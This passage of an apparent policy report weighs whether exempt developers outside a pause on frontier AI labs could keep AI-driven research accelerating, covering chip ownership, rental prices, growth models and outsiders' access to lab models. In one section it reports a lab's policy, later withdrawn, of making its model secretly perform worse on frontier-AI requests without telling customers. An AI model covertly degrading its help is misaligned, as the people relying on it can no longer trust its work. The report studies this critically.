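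Agents may also fail to notice when a finding stops being true. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent working on an image-recognition model with 5.8 million parameters found that removing mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. The agent carried its settings over to a second model with 22 million parameters and rechecked them only when a person told it to. On this model, adding mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The second model also had to recognise 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size alone may not explain the reversal.

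Two other experiments found partial transfer:

- *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) took training programs that agents had found in ten-minute runs and trained new models with them for an hour. Several kept their advantage over the standard program, but the benefit did not last indefinitely. Agents that could combine the earlier discoveries in a new search also improved a 50-million-parameter model without making it larger.
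- *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) selected training data automatically for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tried seven of the selections on one with 7 billion. The two best selections remained the two best, in reverse order, but the third fell to fifth place.

Small experiments therefore seem useful for choosing what to test next, but they cannot show for certain what will work in a large model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but it argues that nobody can tell from small experiments alone whether such a prediction will hold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic. It attributes many failures to badly tuned small models,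 which are unusually sensitive to their settings, and recommends exploring those settings thoroughly before scaling up. Agents are well suited to that work because they can run hundreds of cheap experiments.

Checking whether a change improves a leading model still takes more compute than a small budget buys. A university group could generate a hundred promising changes in a week and be unable to tell which few matter for such a model. A mid-sized lab or a cloud company outside the pause could test them.

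### Small groups and methods that large developers adopted

Muon followed this route from a small experiment to very large models. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, developed it with other contributors in 2024, and it set the contest's third record on a 124-million-parameter model. Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. To make it work at that scale, Moonshot had to stop the parameters from growing too large and rescale the updates, then add another fix for instability when it trained Kimi K2. Developing the original idea took very little computing power, but a company with a large cluster was needed to fix it and show that it worked at scale.

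Universities have produced other widely used methods. A Stanford-led group published FlashAttention in 2022, and it became a standard part of the software for training language models. In 2023 another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between two answers, and Meta used it for Llama 3. People developed both methods without today's research agents, so the examples show that small groups can matter, but not that AI would make such groups more productive.

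These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Muon but not the many optimisers that failed at scale. METR warns that the speedrun's record also leaves out failed ideas. We therefore can't use the successes to estimate how likely a given university project is to matter. The sample may also leave out successes, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their models and may be using academic ideas without outsiders knowing.

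An American pause would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, the known early adopters of Muon. If a small American group published an idea as good as Muon during a pause, the paused labs would have to wait to use it, while foreign developers and exempt American firms could test it at scale immediately.

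## What computing power and model access would unpaused developers have?

Testing a method like Muon on a large model can take thousands of chips. Unpaused developers would have more than enough in total, because the five largest American labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But most of the remaining chips are already being used for other work, and few unpaused developers could gather enough of them for a large training run.

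### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

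Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI computing power at nine times China's, which would give China at most a tenth of the world total. That would leave roughly a fifth or more for everyone else.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of chips sold | H100-equivalents |
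|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | 14 million |
| Chinese companies | At most 10% | At most 2 million |
| SpaceX | 3% | 0.6 million |
| Smaller cloud companies, other companies and universities | At least 16% | At least 3 million |

The last row includes rental companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, so it is unclear how many of these chips an AI start-up could rent.

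Chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power each lab uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies, while Google rents out or uses elsewhere many of the chips its own AI lab might have wanted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five labs uses for research, training and serving customers.

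| User, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | About 9.9 million | | 62% |

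Much of the computing power in the last row recommends videos and chooses advertisements. Some of it runs open-weight models, generates images or supports work in biology and robotics, and up to 5% of the world total runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the cloud companies' own services. If unpaused developers diverted 1% of the 9.9 million H100-equivalents to AI research, they would have about 100,000. Chinese labs would probably be the largest single users among these developers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would mean the Chinese lab still has hundreds of thousands of chips.

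These figures are a year old, and the labs' share has probably risen since. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If the labs' share keeps rising, a later pause would leave a smaller share of computing power outside the labs and free up more of what the labs hold.

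### How the labs divide their share

Epoch AI estimates from reported spending that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Research took a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. At the 2025 split, OpenAI was using around 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of that year.

The other labs' splits are less clear. If all five used half their chips for research, that would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen use a different split in their example of a lab's disclosure: 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% each for safety research and for monitors that check for misuse, and 7% idle. At 64%, the five labs' total would be 3.9 million. Half is the safer guide, because the example was written to illustrate a reporting form and doesn't measure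 any company.

### What 1,000 chips could do

An exempt start-up renting 1,000 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour would pay about $2 million a month, or $24 million a year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for actual deals in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The $2 an hour this report has assumed so far is therefore low, and the earlier H100 rental costs would each be 37% higher at $2.74.

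The start-up has to divide its chips between running agents and running the agents' experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the trade-off:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents supply all the labour, and twice as many chips run twice as many agents, progress is fastest when 55% of the chips run agents. The start-up can split its chips almost evenly, because running agents on 48% of them reduces progress by only about 1%. Running agents on just 10% would reduce it by nearly half.

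*Agents.* One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on 48 H100s. If each copy can serve 100 agents at once, with each agent writing 25 tokens a second, ten copies would run 1,000 agents on 480 H100s. No published measurement supports that speed for this model on these chips, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

These agents would write about 2.2 billion tokens a day, worth around $21,600 at the $10 per million that a hosted service charges for K3.1 Pro's output. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day in August. The start-up's agents would use about as much inference, by cost, as 36 such researchers. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the text the agents read and OpenAI's models have different prices.

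*Experiments.* The other 520 chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, could do this much in 30 days:

520 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ operations

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a month-long run could train a 67-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens. Repeating the training of the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 would take a little over two months, and that of DeepSeek-V3 about six. Training a leading model with 10²⁷ operations would take about 155 years.

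The start-up would learn more from many small runs. In a month, it could train about 4,500 models with 1 billion parameters, each on 20 billion tokens. That would give each of 1,000 agents roughly one experiment a week. If all the agents needed runs of that size, they would spend most of their time waiting, so many would have to run much smaller tests or analyse other agents' results. The start-up might also prefer fewer agents than Tadepalli's model implies, because with a staff of 50, each person would have 20 agents to supervise, day and night.

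Training K3.1 Pro itself further would take about 560 chips with the standard method. The start-up would have just enough if it first switched off one of its ten copies.

### University clusters

Some universities have hundreds of suitable chips. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, and Stanford's Marlowe has 248. Government-funded machines can be larger. Britain's Isambard-AI, run by the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of about the same generation, but researchers across the country share it.

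If one group had all 300 chips at a university like Princeton, it could run three copies of K3.1 Pro on 144 of them and use the other 156 for experiments. Under the same assumptions, the half of OpenAI's computing power that goes to research could support far more copies and experiments.

| | University, 300 chips | Start-up, 1,000 chips | OpenAI's research, about 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at work at once | 300 | 1,000 | 870,000 |
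| Operations for experiments in a month | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest model trained in a month | 37 billion parameters | 67 billion | 2 trillion |
| Or number of 1-billion-parameter trial runs | 1,350 | 4,500 | 3.9 million |

The last column is hypothetical, since OpenAI runs its own models and divides its chips in its own way. Third parties expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to have about four times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as a year earlier, so the ratio between a lab and the start-up may already be in the thousands. A lab that size can check a promising change on a model close to its largest, while the start-up has to extrapolate from models at most a thirtieth as big.

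No university group gets the whole cluster. A group with 30 chips, a tenth of the cluster, could not load K3.1 Pro. It could run Amazon's smaller Ergo on 16 chips and keep 14 for experiments. Or it could rent its agents from a hosted service and use all 30 chips for experiments, which would allow about 260 of the small trial runs a month.

Universities seldom budget for renting agents, since research grants have traditionally paid for chips used in training and simulation. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to computers, could help. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that the programme expand access to computing power for inference as well as training. Wider access would make university groups more productive with or without a pause, so most of the extra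 work would count as baseline outside research.

### Where a paused lab's chips would go

A pause that stopped all research at the five labs would free up around 3 million H100-equivalents, based on 2025 figures, or nearly a fifth of all those running. Few would automatically become available to rent. OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so chips stay in its fleet for years. A paused lab would have to keep paying for its chips and would look for ways to recover the money.

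One way is to sublet them, as SpaceX has done. This year it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips went to another frontier lab, which needed them badly and could outbid smaller customers. During a pause, labs would still want chips for serving customers, and labs with the most demand might rent from labs with the least.

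The rules might also keep the chips freed by a pause off the rental market. Under the strictest of AI Futures' options, a lab must leave any chips that it does not use to serve customers idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing power to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers and about 7 each to safety research and monitoring for misuse, which leaves nothing to rent out.

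Another option would give computing power directly to outsiders. AI Futures suggests that labs could meet the 25% minimum for safety research by donating computing power to safety non-profits. A quarter of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 436,000 H100-equivalents, hundreds of times what the start-up has. Someone would have to check that the non-profits used the donated computing power for safety research, as intended.

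Some of the released chips would also be hard for a newcomer to use. For example, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in Indiana at the end of 2025. Most open research software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a small group would need time to adapt its code.

### What might happen to rental prices

If the labs did put all 3 million H100-equivalents on the market, the price should fall, but probably not for long. At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock would have added that many in about two months. Despite that growth, rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying more computing power.

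Other customers would also take much of the freed capacity. In September, the average H100 rental price on the trading platform Ornn reached $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier. Companies unable to get newer chips were turning to the H100, which went on sale in 2022 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, in Korean). Nebius, a smaller rental company, is already lining up customers for data centres it has not finished, an executive told The Information.

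A long pause could lower the price of computing power more by reducing the labs' new orders than by releasing their existing chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If a year-long pause led the labs to cancel much of their expansion, cloud companies would have new data centres to fill and probably cut prices. But if the labs expected the pause to end soon, or expected to serve many more customers in the meantime, they would keep ordering.

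Even a large fall in chip rental prices would do little to close the gap between a start-up and a frontier lab. On a budget of $20 million a year, a start-up can rent about 830 H100s at $2.74 an hour, or 1,140 at $2. Even at the lower price, OpenAI's research would still have had more than 700 times as many chips as the start-up. Cheaper chips would matter more to mid-sized labs outside the pause, which could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

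### Renting the paused labs' models

The most obvious use for a paused lab's chips is to serve more customers, which would give outsiders more access to research agents that are better than K3.1 Pro or anything else they could download.

In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of a lab's computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A lab the size of Anthropic at the end of 2025 would increase the computing power serving customers from about 226,000 H100-equivalents to 607,000. Across all five labs, the increase would be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents. If customers used 1% of that for AI research, it could support about 41,000 agents at the speed assumed for K3.1 Pro, 41 times as many as the start-up runs.

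The real increase would probably be smaller. A lab that already used half its chips to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could at most double that number. Under AI Futures' 70% minimum, it would have to use only 40% more chips for customers than it already did.

If the start-up used only hosted agents and stopped running K3.1 Pro, it could use all 1,000 of its H100s for experiments and run 1.9 times as many, but it would have to pay for the agents separately. If a paused lab could not improve its hosted models, they would lose their advantage over time because open-weight models would keep getting better.

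How much unpaused developers could use frontier labs' models for AI research would depend on whose use the pause limited. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project, distinguishes limits on a company's internal use of its models from "uniform" limits, which also cover outside use. Under a nine-month internal limit, a lab could not use its newest model for AI research until nine months after training it, but an exempt start-up could rent the model for that research as soon as it went on sale. Under a uniform limit, the start-up would have to wait too.

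Outsiders would have stronger agents if labs had to release new models before using them for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring labs to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates from a chart in METR's report that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones, on average, between late February and late September. If those points are comparable with Epoch AI's, the lead was around four months. Either proposal would remove it.

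There is a serious case for public access. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that a wide gap between internal and public models would leave society less able to understand and react to AI, and would concentrate power in the labs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also value outside access because it spreads both power and information about what models can do. A pause designed with these aims would deliberately leave outsiders with strong agents.

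A uniform limit would avoid that, but only for hosted models. Today's open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three to seven months on most measures. If the limit barred customers from using hosted models less than nine months old for AI research, open-weight models would generally be better than the hosted models outsiders could legally use, so outsiders would download one instead.

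### Terms of use, monitoring and ordinary demand

Labs already have reasons to refuse some of this work. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and in June it went further with Claude Fable 5. According to the model's system card, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, software for training across many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic could do this by altering the customer's prompt or the model's internal workings, and it would not tell the customer.

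Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains AI models for it, objected that a customer who got a bad answer could not know whether Anthropic had caused it. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that Anthropic backed down two days after the system card came out. A lab can hold back its models' help with AI research, but its customers may not tolerate it, especially if the lab does this secretly. A paused lab that depended on customers for all its income would have even less reason to annoy them.

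The original policy was also narrow. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026). A start-up building a training system for thousands of chips might well have triggered it, but a student asking an agent to tune a small model's training script probably would not have. The small experiments that produced Muon were much more like the student's. Widening the policy to cover such experiments would affect many ordinary software companies, which now train small models of their own.

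Monitoring could also miss some AI research. Some business customers have agreements under which the lab keeps no record of their conversations. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would show how many tokens such a customer used but include no transcript, so an auditor could not tell AI research from other work. Outsiders can also get closed models through cloud companies. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon and Microsoft now sell access to OpenAI's models and Claude, while Google sells Claude and Gemini. A lab that wanted to stop its customers from doing AI research would need these companies to check their customers as well.

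The biggest obstacle for outside researchers may be competition from ordinary customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because businesses wanted more coding and office work from its agents. Paused labs would sell much of their extra capacity to businesses like these. A small research group would still benefit, because it needs only a tiny fraction of that capacity and can pay the same price per token as everyone else. Getting chips for its experiments would be much harder.

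## How much of the acceleration could outside research sustain?

A developer not bound by the pause could have agents almost as good as a frontier lab's but only a few percent of its chips, or far fewer. A standard economic model of research can be used to estimate roughly how fast such a developer would progress relative to the labs, given its share of the chips. Nobody has measured the model's parameters well, so the results here are illustrative. The model is still useful because it separates the question of whether the acceleration loop speeds up from the question of how fast it runs.

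### A simple model of the loop

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *C* be research compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered:

yearly gain in A = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

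*R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. λ measures the returns to doing more research at once. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size improves efficiency half as fast, in percentage terms, once efficiency has quadrupled.

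In AI-driven research, agents supply most of the effort. More chips can run more agents, and more efficient software gets more work out of each chip. The simplest assumption is that *R* is proportional to *A* × *C*. Replacing *R* with *A* × *C* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Efficiency growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is larger, growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the agents improve. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a steady rate. Having less research compute slows every step by the same factor but doesn't change whether growth accelerates.

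Suppose λ is 0.5 and a frontier lab's efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. An outside group starts with equally efficient methods and 5% of the lab's research compute. Since 0.05^0.5 is about 0.22, the group starts at about 22% of the lab's pace and needs about 4.5 times as long for each step.

| Months for the first, second and third doubling of efficiency | Frontier lab | Outside group with 5% of the compute |
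|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3, growth accelerates | 7.1, 6.2, 5.4 | 32, 28, 24 |
| β = 0.5, growth is steady | 7.6, 7.6, 7.6 | 34, 34, 34 |
| β = 0.7, growth slows | 8.1, 9.3, 10.7 | 36, 42, 48 |

In the first row, the outside group has an acceleration loop of its own, but its third doubling still takes two years.

### What a small share of the chips buys

The right comparison is with a single leading lab, because the labs don't share their research with each other. On the 2025 estimates, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, so 5% of its research compute would be 43,500. The start-up with 1,000 chips has 0.11% of OpenAI's research compute. At λ = 0.5, it would move at 3.4% of the lab's pace and need 29 years to match a year of the lab's progress.

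Outside groups would move much faster if they shared their results. If ten groups have 0.5% each and share nothing, each moves at about 7% of the frontier pace, and they spend much of their time rediscovering the same things. If they pooled their results immediately and never duplicated an experiment, they would move at 22%, like the single group with 5%. Real groups would fall somewhere in between, since universities publish most of their work and start-ups keep some of theirs secret.

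The results depend heavily on λ:

| Share of the lab's research compute | H100-equivalents | Pace if λ = 0.3 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1,000 | 13% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 4,350 | 20% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 43,500 | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| 16% | 139,000 | 58% | 40% | 16% |

A low λ helps small groups relative to the labs, because the labs get little from their extra agents. METR's speedrun experiment provides some evidence that λ is low for agents working alone. The agents found improvements early but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more agents currently adds little to the loop. But the speedrun is a heavily optimised contest with a narrow goal, so agents may have more left to find elsewhere.

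The model also applies to compute that a pause displaces to outside groups. Suppose one outside group would have had 4% of the lab's research compute without a pause, and the pause brings it another 1%. Its pace rises from 20% to 22%. If the extra chips went instead to a new group that shared nothing, the new group would move at 10% and the leading outside group would stay at 20%. In this example, most of the outside progress would have happened without the pause, and the displaced chips speed up the leading outside group only if they go to it or to a group that shares results with it.

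### Can agents replace experiments?

The model assumes that research effort consists entirely of agents' work, but agents also need chips to test their ideas. The formula that Tadepalli takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, allows for both. Putting that mix into the growth model changes the result to:

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(0.55λ − β)

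Having fewer chips has the same effect as before, but acceleration is harder to achieve because better software improves the agents without adding chips for experiments. At λ = 0.5, growth now accelerates only if β is below 0.275, down from 0.5. Greenblatt's original formula also has no penalty for duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1, so a group with 5% of the compute moves at 5% of the pace.

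The formula assumes that agents can partly make up for a lack of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how the labs' ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Labour and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the whole process. If σ is zero, they have to be used in fixed proportions.

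Their first version put σ at 2.58, because the labs bought far more computing power per employee as its price fell. The second version allowed for the growth of frontier models, which had made the cost of running an experiment close to the frontier's size rise faster than wages. It put σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

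In the first version, the condition for explosive growth is that λ exceeds β, as in the simple model. In the second, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In that version, an outside group would reach a point where more or better agents added almost nothing, because it couldn't run enough large experiments.

A start-up trying to improve the largest models would reach that point quickly. Even if experiments a thousandth the size of a leading model's training run were reliable guides, the start-up's 520 chips for experiments could complete only one every two months. It could avoid much of the problem by working on smaller models, but its results might be less useful for large ones.

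Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong. They had 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is one of the things the second version is meant to measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They now describe the earlier findings as inconclusive.

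Other work mostly assumes an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on how AI labour replaces human labour and deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the process.

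*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once the two are of similar size, it argues, total research labour would grow much faster than it ever has, and technology would advance much faster too. That could continue during a pause, since unpaused developers would still be adding chips and improving their software. But the argument is about the world's total research labour, and a small group would have only a tiny part of it. Parrack, also at Forethought, notes that more computing power provides more AI researchers and lets them run more experiments in parallel. This applies better to small groups, since a group short of chips would have fewer AI researchers and run fewer experiments.

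The labs' spending suggests that agents can do at least some of the work. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of its research compute that runs internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI probably would not have made that change if it expected its agents only to wait for experiments. But the share started very low, and a lab with hundreds of thousands of chips can add agents without running short of experiments. A middle position like Greenblatt's is the most reasonable guess, and it implies slower progress and a weaker loop for outsiders than the simplest model does.

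### Is the loop strong enough to accelerate by itself?

Frontier labs have also been adding staff and chips, so their rapid progress doesn't show that AI is improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more of either. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what that would take. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, which makes λ and β about equal. They use Epoch's Capabilities Index to estimate how much a more efficient training method improves a model.

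On their figures, acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with the first version of its coding agent. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high, but even if it is right, the gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point.

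With λ at 0.5, a return of 9% puts the loop close to the slowing row of the first table. An outside group with a fixed number of chips would therefore keep improving its methods, but more slowly each year. The labs can offset this slowdown by buying more chips, but a start-up on a fixed budget can't buy nearly as many.

Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon. The calculation also uses 2024 estimates of algorithmic progress, and other estimates are as high as tenfold a year. If the return passed 15%, anyone outside the labs who could download a model above that level would also have the stronger loop, though their chips would limit its speed.

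### Gains that appear only at large scale

An improvement in efficiency can also help a large developer much more than a small one. By an earlier estimate, better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations. Together, the changes they tested made training these small models only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to only about 76 times.

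Their explanation is that the most important innovations help more as models get larger. The biggest was the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of neural network, by the Transformer. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the switch to early Transformers alone reduced the computation needed at the size of notable 2023 models by a factor of 352. Developers had also been making their models too large for the amount of training text, and correcting that reduced computation by another factor of 3.7 at the same size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

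The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at larger sizes. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference between the designs by 25% in either direction. Their study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so it provides little evidence about whether today's improvements depend on scale in the same way.

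Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. Unpaused developers could still get more than the small gains. The gains were weakest at around 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 can do in under half a minute. The 2023 models in the calculation took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and the start-up can do 40 times that many in a month of experiments. It could therefore use the Transformer and nearly every other known method at a size where they work well.

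New methods are the harder problem, because an idea that helps only models trained with 10²⁶ operations could look useless in a start-up's experiments, and its agents would discard it. A frontier lab could test the idea at that scale. Agents have also already made choices in small experiments that did not transfer to larger ones, such as a batch size that suits only short runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the earlier findings as showing that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. On a logarithmic scale, a small developer would then progress about 44% as fast as a large one, before counting its shortage of agents and experiments.

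Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but offer another reason. Developers may have found methods that suit ever larger training runs because that is what they were planning. If they had expected to have the same number of chips for years, they would have looked for ways to use small training runs better, as academic groups already do.

A pause would give most of the people still working an incentive to look for methods that work at small scale. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Meta when it trained DeepSeek-V3 cheaply, which suggests that a shortage can push researchers in this direction. A forecast based on the labs' past discoveries could therefore underestimate what outsiders would find once they were looking for small-scale methods, though the incentive doesn't guarantee that good ones exist.

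### What the modelled delays imply for outsiders

Forecasts of milder restrictions on the labs give some idea of how much research depends on having the newest models and the most chips. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day version of Amodei's waiting period to AI Futures' forecasting model. In the model, the wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, delayed it by 37 days.

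Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the same forecasting model for earlier milestones:

| Restriction on the labs | What it would delay | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
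| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one main training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The last row is Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for a cap starting in January 2027. All these numbers come from AI Futures or its forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland warns that the estimates for the waiting periods have wide ranges, and thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

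A waiting period has a small effect because the lab continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use. The total delay can still exceed the 60-day wait, because each new model arrives later and then goes through its own waiting period.

By rough arithmetic, a lab using a slightly older model would lose little of its pace. The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a model from 60 days ago is about 2.3 points behind. If each point adds 9% to research effort, a lab using the older model has 82% of the effort it would have with the newest one. At λ = 0.5, it keeps about 91% of its pace.

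The same calculation applies to an outsider using open-weight agents. If those agents are seven months behind the labs' best, which is at the pessimistic end of the measured lags, they score about eight points lower on the index. The outsider then gets half as much research effort from the same chips and moves at 70% of the pace. Even if each point is worth 15% in research effort, it moves at 57% of the pace. A group with only 5% of the chips moves at 22%. An outsider's shortage of chips would probably slow it much more than its older agents would.

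The waiting-period forecasts therefore support the view that research can continue without the newest model, but they don't show that it would continue at the same speed outside the labs, because the lab in the forecast still has all its chips and staff and keeps training new models. elifland and romeo add that a compute cap slows research immediately, while most of the benefit of a waiting period comes in the longer term. AI Futures expects a nine-month wait to allow faster progress at first and slower progress once models are more capable. Relying on older models could also become a bigger handicap for outsiders if agents were contributing much more to research by the time the pause began.

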